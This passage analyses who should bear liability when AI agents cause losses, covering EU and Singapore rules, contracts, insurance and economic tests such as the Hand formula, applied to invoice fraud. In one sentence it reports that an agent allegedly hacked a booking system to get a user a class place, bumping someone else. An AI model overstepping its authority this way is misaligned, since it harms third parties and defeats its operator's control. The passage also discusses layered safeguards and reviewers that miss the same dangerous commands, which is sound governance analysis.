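In the EU, the authority that supervises an agent depends on who built the agent and its underlying model. The EU's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. National authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office would normally supervise ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority would supervise an accounts assistant built on another company's model, even if both agents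 made the same mistake.

Data protection law also applies when an agent handles personal data. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that the regulators in France, Spain and the UK have all published on agents. European data protection law puts the main responsibility on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. The firm is the controller for the customer mailing list, so it would be mainly responsible if the assistant emailed one customer's details to the other 399.

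### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and revised it in May. Irreversible actions are central to the framework. It belongs to a set of guidance that Conventus Law describes as non-binding, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. A court or a customer could still use it as evidence of what careful companies do.

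The framework names six kinds of participant: model developers, platform providers, system providers (the application builders), tooling providers, deployers and end users. It holds that organizations "remain accountable" as deployers for what their agents do. Most of the practical tasks also fall inside the deploying organization:

| Group | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach |
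| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses |
| Users | Attend training, follow the rules and report problems |

In a firm of six people, the owner might hold the first three roles and have the skills for one of them.

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It observes that a change can be hard to reverse because it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does. This would cover the assistant's acceptance of an order at $12, which the firm can delete from its own records but not from the customer's.

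IMDA suggests that the software refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached. That is stricter than the ten-minute hold on the price email. Under IMDA's default, the email would have stayed in the outbox until the meeting ended at 2:30. This suits mass emails and payments to new accounts, but it would be a nuisance for routine replies.

The framework recommends controls in the system over instructions in the prompt, which users can bypass and agents can lose, as Summer Yue's agent did when software summarized her conversation. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers refuse requests and how quickly they decide, because a low refusal rate may mean they approve everything. A low rate doesn't prove inattention, so a firm could learn more by occasionally submitting a false invoice to see whether the reviewer stops it.

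### How companies apply the guidance

Before its agent began handling internal IT requests, the business software company Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the agent's work. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer and proposes fixes for an engineer to approve on another 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

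The first group includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. Dayos relies partly on reviewing a sample of them every two weeks. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, restoring the old access doesn't undo whatever the impostor has already read. By Waghmare and Sufi's test, such a reset isn't restorable, and an audit two weeks later would come too late.

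Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, puts firmer limits on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Bank account numbers stay in a protected part of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. Like the strong payment schema, this design keeps a misleading document from redirecting a payment, but money could still go to the wrong account if the bank details on record are wrong.

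Both companies built or control their own agents, but the small firm rents one. For rented agents, IMDA recommends stating in the contract who must do what, asking the supplier for narrow credentials and logs of tool calls, and reconsidering the purchase if the supplier's answers leave gaps. A large customer can negotiate such terms, but a firm paying a few hundred dollars a month will usually have to accept the supplier's terms or find another product. It can still ask for the logs and refuse to connect its bank account.

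### What governance staff report

Making the deployer accountable works only if somebody in the organization knows which agents exist and who looks after them. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in companies expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Some companies had thousands of agents, many created by employees with no technical training. Practitioners understood that regulators want the deployer, rather than the model vendor, to be responsible, but said that deployers find it hard to keep a person in charge of every agent and every decision.

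A particular worry was that an agent usually runs with the access rights of whoever created it. One interviewee in healthcare described a colleague who is allowed to see patient records, builds an agent and shares it with someone who isn't allowed to see them. That person can then get the records by asking the agent. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The records leaked even though the colleague followed that rule, so the agent's software has to check the rights of the person making each request as well as those of its creator.

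The same problem could arise if the firm's owner sets up the assistant with their own bank login and a temporary employee types the request. Afterward, both people would seem to have authorized the payment, though neither may have decided to make it.

The practitioners' first remedy was a register of each agent's owner, location and status. Elsayed and Jones propose adding a short card for each agent that lists its tools, level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails.

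These results are best read as a list of what specialists fear. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Such a product could naturally include registers and automatically generated agent cards. They don't explain how they chose the participants or count how often a company failed to find a responsible person after a real loss. Such a count would be much stronger evidence that the usual assignment of duties fails.

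### A $40,000 loss under a capped contract

When neither a regulator nor a court has decided who bears the loss, the contract between the firm and the builder usually does. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the product is error-free, exclude indirect losses, and cap what the supplier owes at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Many also make the customer responsible for checking results.

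Suppose the firm pays $200 a month for its assistant under a contract of this kind. A fraudster sends a series of false invoices, and in one week the assistant makes eight payments of $5,000. None of the money comes back. The $40,000 would pass through the contract like this:

1. The firm has to show that the builder broke a promise. If the contract offers the product "as is", there may be no promise to break, and the firm recovers nothing.
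2. If the builder had promised to check account numbers and didn't, it can reply that the firm broke its own duty to review payments. That reply is weak if the product never displayed them.
3. If the firm wins both arguments, the cap limits its recovery to 12 × $200, or $2,400. The firm bears the other $37,600, which is 94% of the loss.
4. The builder may try to pass its $2,400 on to the model developer, but it will run into the disclaimers in its own contract. The firm has no contract with the model developer at all.

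An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims, would probably not change the result. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend certain business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Those promises don't cover money a customer has sent to a thief.

The cap also weakens the builder's reason to prevent the loss. Suppose the builder has 2,000 customers on the same terms, and ten of them lose $40,000 each every year. A check on account numbers that prevented nine of those losses would save customers $360,000 a year, but it would save the builder at most $21,600 in compensation (nine payments of $2,400). If the check cost $60,000 a year to run, fear of liability alone wouldn't persuade the builder to add it, even though it would be well worth having. Competition might, if customers could tell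 which products include such a check.

A more useful contract would include a specific promise, such as "the assistant will not pay an account missing from the customer's records without approval", with a separate liability cap of perhaps $50,000 for breaking it. The builder can keep that promise with ordinary code, without guaranteeing how a language model will behave. The firm would recover its $40,000 if the code failed, but would have no claim if an employee saw the new account number and approved the payment anyway.

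### Insurance

The builder's liability insurance won't cover much of the firm's remaining $37,600 loss, because it generally pays only what the builder legally owes, and the contract has reduced that to $2,400.

The firm's own general liability policy is also unlikely to pay, because these policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain claims such as defamation, and the firm has only lost money. Insurers have started to narrow this coverage for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions matter more for other accidents, such as an agent publishing a defamatory post.

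A crime policy is more promising if it covers fraud by deception, which typically means that someone tricked an employee into sending money. An insurer could object, as a UK payment company might, that the fraudster tricked only software. This objection would be strongest if the assistant paid invoices on a schedule and nobody read them. Insurance written for agents would need to cover payments that no person was deceived into making, and the insurer would reasonably want to see the agent's permission settings and logs before setting a price.

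The deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears, can matter as much as the policy's wording. With a deductible of $5,000, the policy would pay nothing toward the original $4,800 loss. It would pay $35,000 toward the $40,000 loss if the insurer treated the eight payments as one loss, and nothing if it treated them as eight separate losses.

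## Arguments over who should carry the duty

The capped contract leaves the firm with 94% of a $40,000 loss mainly because the builder wrote it. Economists who study accident law would instead ask which party could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

### The cheapest cost avoider and the Hand formula

The cheapest cost avoider test comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who applied it to accidents that any one of several parties could prevent. In a survey of the field, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain why the law has to pick the cheapest cost avoider. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree beforehand that this party should take the precaution. In practice, a small firm, a software company, a model developer and a bank will not negotiate such an agreement before each invoice.

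Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the resulting loss *L*. The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), in which the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo. Employees of two other companies had misjudged its mooring lines. But the barge's own attendant had been away for 21 hours, and nearby tugs could have pumped the barge out if anyone aboard had raised the alarm. The court split the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner and the two other companies. Several parties can therefore be careless at once under the formula, whereas Calabresi's test picks one.

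### The invoice fraud in numbers

Suppose the firm's assistant makes 20 payments a year to unfamiliar accounts, one in 100 of them is fraudulent, and each fraud costs $4,800. With no safeguards, the firm loses an average of 20 × 0.01 × $4,800, or $960 a year. The figures for the four precautions below are also assumptions, chosen to show the method:

| Precaution | Yearly cost per firm | Frauds stopped | Loss prevented | Cost plus remaining loss |
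|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model to question new bank details | $30 | 40% | $384 | $606 |
| The builder checks each payee against past payments | $70 | 90% | $864 | $166 |
| The operator caps the assistant's payments at $1,000 | $500 | 60% | $576 | $884 |
| The bank compares the payee's name with the account holder's | $60 | 70% | $672 | $348 |

The developer spends $3 million a year, spread over 100,000 firms. The builder spends $60,000 a year on software for 2,000 customers, plus $2 of support staff time on each unfamiliar payee. Under the cap, an employee pays 100 larger invoices by hand, at $5 each, and notices some of the frauds. The bank's check costs 10 cents for each of 600 payments.

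Each precaution costs less than the loss it prevents, so each passes the Hand formula on its own. The builder is the cheapest cost avoider because its check gives the lowest total in the last column. Retraining costs the least but leaves most of the loss.

Whether a firm is careless to leave out a precaution depends on which others are already in place. Schäfer and Schönenberger read the Hand formula as comparing the cost of each extra precaution with the extra loss it would prevent. After the builder's check, only $96 of loss remains. If the bank's check stops 70% of that, it prevents $67.20 of loss at a cost of $60, which is barely worthwhile. The cap would prevent $57.60 of loss at a cost of $500, so a firm that leaves it out is no longer careless.

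The cheapest cost avoider also depends on how many customers the builder has. For a builder with 50 customers, the payee check would cost $1,240 per firm, more than the loss it prevents, and the bank would become the cheapest cost avoider. The bank's check also protects people who pay by hand, and retraining may improve other behavior, so counting the full cost of either measure against this one fraud makes it look too expensive.

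A court would struggle to find these numbers. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) putting the loss on the party best placed to compare the costs and act on the result, so that the court needn't do the calculation. On the assumed figures, the small firm would see one attempted fraud every five years, while the builder would see 400 a year across its customers. The builder is therefore much better placed to learn what a fraud costs and how often a check works.

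### How layers combine

When several safeguards work independently, the expected loss is

expected loss = *N* × *e* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *L*

where *N* is the number of actions, *e* the rate at which the model proposes harmful ones, each *m* the share of harmful actions that a layer misses, and *L* the loss from each. The builder's 2,000 customers make 40,000 payments a year to unfamiliar accounts. Retraining cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.6%. The payee check misses 10% of the frauds, the cap 40% and the bank 30%:

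40,000 × 0.006 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 × $4,800 = $13,824

About three frauds a year succeed, instead of 400 costing $1.92 million.

That multiplication works only if a fraud that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose a fraudster opens an account in a name nearly identical to a supplier's and persuades the firm to change the supplier's details in its records. The model and the payee check both find matching details. The employee who pays large invoices by hand trusts the same records, and the bank sees a plausible name.

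If 20 of the 400 frauds are of this kind and get past every layer, about 21 succeed, even if each layer's overall miss rate stays the same. The loss rises from about $14,000 to about $101,000. In the extreme case, the three weaker layers catch nothing that the payee check misses, and 40 frauds succeed. Phoning the supplier at a number from an old contract might help, but another check against the same records wouldn't.

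Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that, in practice, layered safeguards tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore have underestimated the share of dangerous commands that got past both.

Products that use the same model share its flaws, which engineers call common-mode failure. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) traces such flaws to training, which merges many people's judgment into one set of weights. A builder that uses the same model to propose payments and to review them risks the same mistake at both steps.

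### Operator first

The operator chose the task, granted the permissions and gets the benefit. Jack Solowey, writing for the Cato Institute in 2024, applied Calabresi's test to securities firms that use a general-purpose model. Solowey thinks such a firm is far more likely than the developer to be better placed to prevent violations, because it may have a dedicated compliance team. Burgess, who holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible, adds that users usually accept the risk when they agree to a tool's terms, which leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

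In *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warns that if courts consistently held developers liable for what users do with general-purpose tools, only the largest companies might survive. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in who is held liable.

Putting the operator first works well in the wrong-price case, because only the firm knows that the product costs $120, and none of the four precautions in the table would catch an email that gives the price as $12. It works less well in the invoice case, because a six-person firm has no compliance team and can't inspect the model. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) says more generally that deployers and users know more about how they are using AI but may lack the resources or incentives to prevent harm. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, warns that the person closest to the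 harm, such as a doctor or loan officer, often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little control over the risks in the system.

A user who chooses a task also doesn't necessarily choose how an agent does it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Asking for a place doesn't amount to ordering the agent to hack the system.

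### Developer first

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the economic case for starting with the developer. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and other parties can hardly detect or fix a flaw inside the model. It can also spread the cost of safety through its prices. Roger Traynor, a California judge, made this last point about manufacturers in 1944, writing that a manufacturer can insure the risk of injury and distribute it "among the public as a cost of doing business" (quoted in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

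Spreading a loss doesn't reduce it, though. If the developer in the example compensated all 100,000 firms and recovered the money through its prices, each firm would still pay $960 a year on average. Customers who never let an agent access their bank accounts would help pay for the losses of those who do.

Segal argues that liability should fall on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe and manage risk across a population of users. Signs that a party fills this role include control over training data, model design and monitoring. These signs point to the developer for flaws in the model, but a builder that logs every payment may be better able to detect invoice fraud.

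Singhal traces responsibility to the people who produced the model's data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set its safety thresholds. In an example Singhal takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a speed bump keeps slowing drivers after the engineer who wanted them to slow down has left. A model likewise carries out judgments that people built into it. On this view, a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a limit that people set, in a situation they didn't foresee. Singhal argues that blaming the model protects those people, and calls this the mirror image of Elish's moral crumple zone.

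Singhal proposes that a developer that keeps its training practices secret should be held responsible for every reported harm unless it can show that its model wasn't the cause. A developer that registers those practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognized standard. This would give developers a strong reason to disclose, but the penalty for secrecy is severe. It is easy to show that a model proposed a payment, but that doesn't establish that better training would have prevented the payment.

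Singhal's own analysis also counts against making the developer solely responsible. The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. But a model has only the information in its context, so training can't help it distinguish a genuine change of bank details from a forged one if the emails look identical. A developer liable for every forgery could protect itself only by making the model flag every change, even in products where a payee check already guards against forgery.

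Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own for the most advanced models, and "in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on the developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to verify that developers investigate properly. That argument is about dangers that nobody yet understands well. Invoice fraud is familiar, so courts could judge precautions against it without new research.

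### Builder first

The builder connects the model to the bank account, and its code receives the tool call while the call is still easy to stop. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the user's authorization, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance. The platform the agent acts on would be responsible for weak authentication and for refusing to honor valid permissions, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under these rules, a firm whose assistant paid a new account without showing any warning would have a good claim against the builder.

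Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, likewise treats financial AI separately from AI that causes physical injury. For some physical harms, Logue would replace lawsuits with a scheme modeled on workers' compensation. When a financial AI transaction goes wrong, the developer or adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. In the invoice case, that description fits the company that supplies the payment product better than the one that trained the general-purpose model.

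*Operational Agency* (2026) would make it harder to call such a loss unforeseeable. It treats a developer as knowing about any risk identified in the AI's own logs or risk assessments. If the same rule applied to builders, a log in which the assistant noted the unfamiliar account and then paid it would be damaging evidence. However, the rule could encourage companies to keep fewer logs so that they have less to explain. It would need to come with a duty to keep logs, as in *Delegation Rights*.

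A builder may also be too poor to pay for the harm its agent causes. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that a company takes too little care if the damages could exceed everything it owns, because it ignores the part it could never pay. *Delegation Rights* suggests requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond. This requirement protects customers but makes it harder for a small company to enter the market.

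Another question is whether the builder should pay only when it was careless. Suppose automatic payment is worth $100 a year to each customer, and the builder charges that full amount. It spends $80 per customer on every reasonable precaution, and the remaining frauds cost the customer $30. If the builder is liable only for carelessness, it makes $20 and keeps offering the service, even though the service costs $10 more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the builder would have to cover the frauds despite its care, so it would lose $10 and withdraw the service. Strict liability thus affects how many payments companies hand to agents, as well as how carefully they do it.

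### Shared liability

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) offers the most developed plan for sharing the duty. The division depends on whether the person harmed chose to rely on the agent. The small firm did, unlike a customer who lost money because of the wrong price or the person bumped from the fitness class.

People harmed by an agent they never chose should be able to claim against both the developer and the deployer. Herbosch favors strict liability for the developer, reduced when the deployer was careless. The deployer would be responsible for an unreasonable decision to rely on the agent, and the more it knew, the greater its duty would be. A developer that clearly explains its product's weaknesses therefore shifts some responsibility to the deployer. This is fair to a bank with its own engineers, but a small firm given a 40-page list of possible errors would take on the blame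 without any practical way to avoid them.

The framework leaves open how to divide liability between the company that trains the model and others higher in the supply chain, because Herbosch treats them as a single "developer". Herbosch says the same principles would apply between them if they are separate. Under those principles, a builder that knows the model sometimes pays false invoices has a greater duty to check payees, and a model developer that hid the problem has a weaker defense.

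Herbosch also suggests a response to the argument that a precaution might have failed anyway. In some medical cases, courts multiply the patient's loss by the chance that proper treatment would have prevented it. Under the same rule, if a payee check stops 90% of such frauds, a builder that left it out would owe 90% of the $4,800 loss, or $4,320.

*Mapping AI Policy* discusses joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any liable company. This helps if the builder is bankrupt. The paper suggests it mainly for harms that are wrong in any context, such as making images of child sexual abuse. A bank transfer is harmful only in some contexts, so the developer could have to pay for a loss that depended on facts only the builder and the firm had.

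Sharing the duty can also spread blame so widely that nobody acts. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) analyzes accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. When one party takes care, the expected liability of both falls, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other.

The invoice example can produce the same result. Suppose the law splits every loss equally among the four parties, whoever was at fault. The builder's $70 check would save it $216 if nobody else acted. If the builder expects the bank to check names, that saving falls to $64.80, so it leaves the check out. If the bank expects the builder to check payees, its own $60 check would save it only $16.80. If each relies on the other, neither adds a check.

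Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favor fines for leaving out a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. The builder then can't benefit from the bank's care. They acknowledge that their model assumes an ideal regulator, free from the influence of the companies it oversees. *Mapping AI Policy* adds that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. A payee check suits this approach because a regulator can test it with a false invoice, while testing a model's judgment is much harder.

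Dividing losses according to fault would also help. If a clear rule required the builder's check, a builder that skipped it could bear the whole $4,800 loss, provided the bank had been careful. The chip liability shift used similar logic. However, the parties have to know the rule in advance, and no court appears to have set one for agents.

Even then, someone has to take the share of blame that people give to the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* had mock jurors divide fault among a victim, a deployer, a user and an AI system, and then studied how they reassigned the AI's share. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants gave the AI 15%. In the $4,800 fraud, that share would be $720. The deployer would pay it if it absorbed the AI's fault, and the victim would lose it if the jurors reassigned that fault to the victim.

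Singhal avoids this problem by assigning the model no share of the responsibility, but traces the model's judgment to a very large number of people. Singhal limits each person's accountability by their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Under that limit, someone who ranked sample answers two years earlier would not be accountable, but the manager who decided to ship a payment tool without a payee check would be.

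### When the party that should act has insurance

Insurance can weaken any of these arrangements. If the firm's policy repays every fraud and its premium never changes, the firm gains nothing by spending $500 on a cap. Likewise, the builder gains nothing by checking payees if its insurer charges a flat $960 per customer. If the insurer lowers the premium to $96 for builders that check payees, the builder has good reason to spend $70 on the check, because it saves $864 on the premium.

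A deductible also gives the customer a reason to be careful. This works better for a builder that handles thousands of payments than for a firm that can't judge the risk. Herbosch would go further and have insurance schemes or public subsidies cover part of the harm when agents benefit people who don't pay for them, for example by speeding up drug research. An assistant that pays a firm's invoices mainly benefits the firm and the companies that sell the assistant, so the case for a public subsidy is weak.
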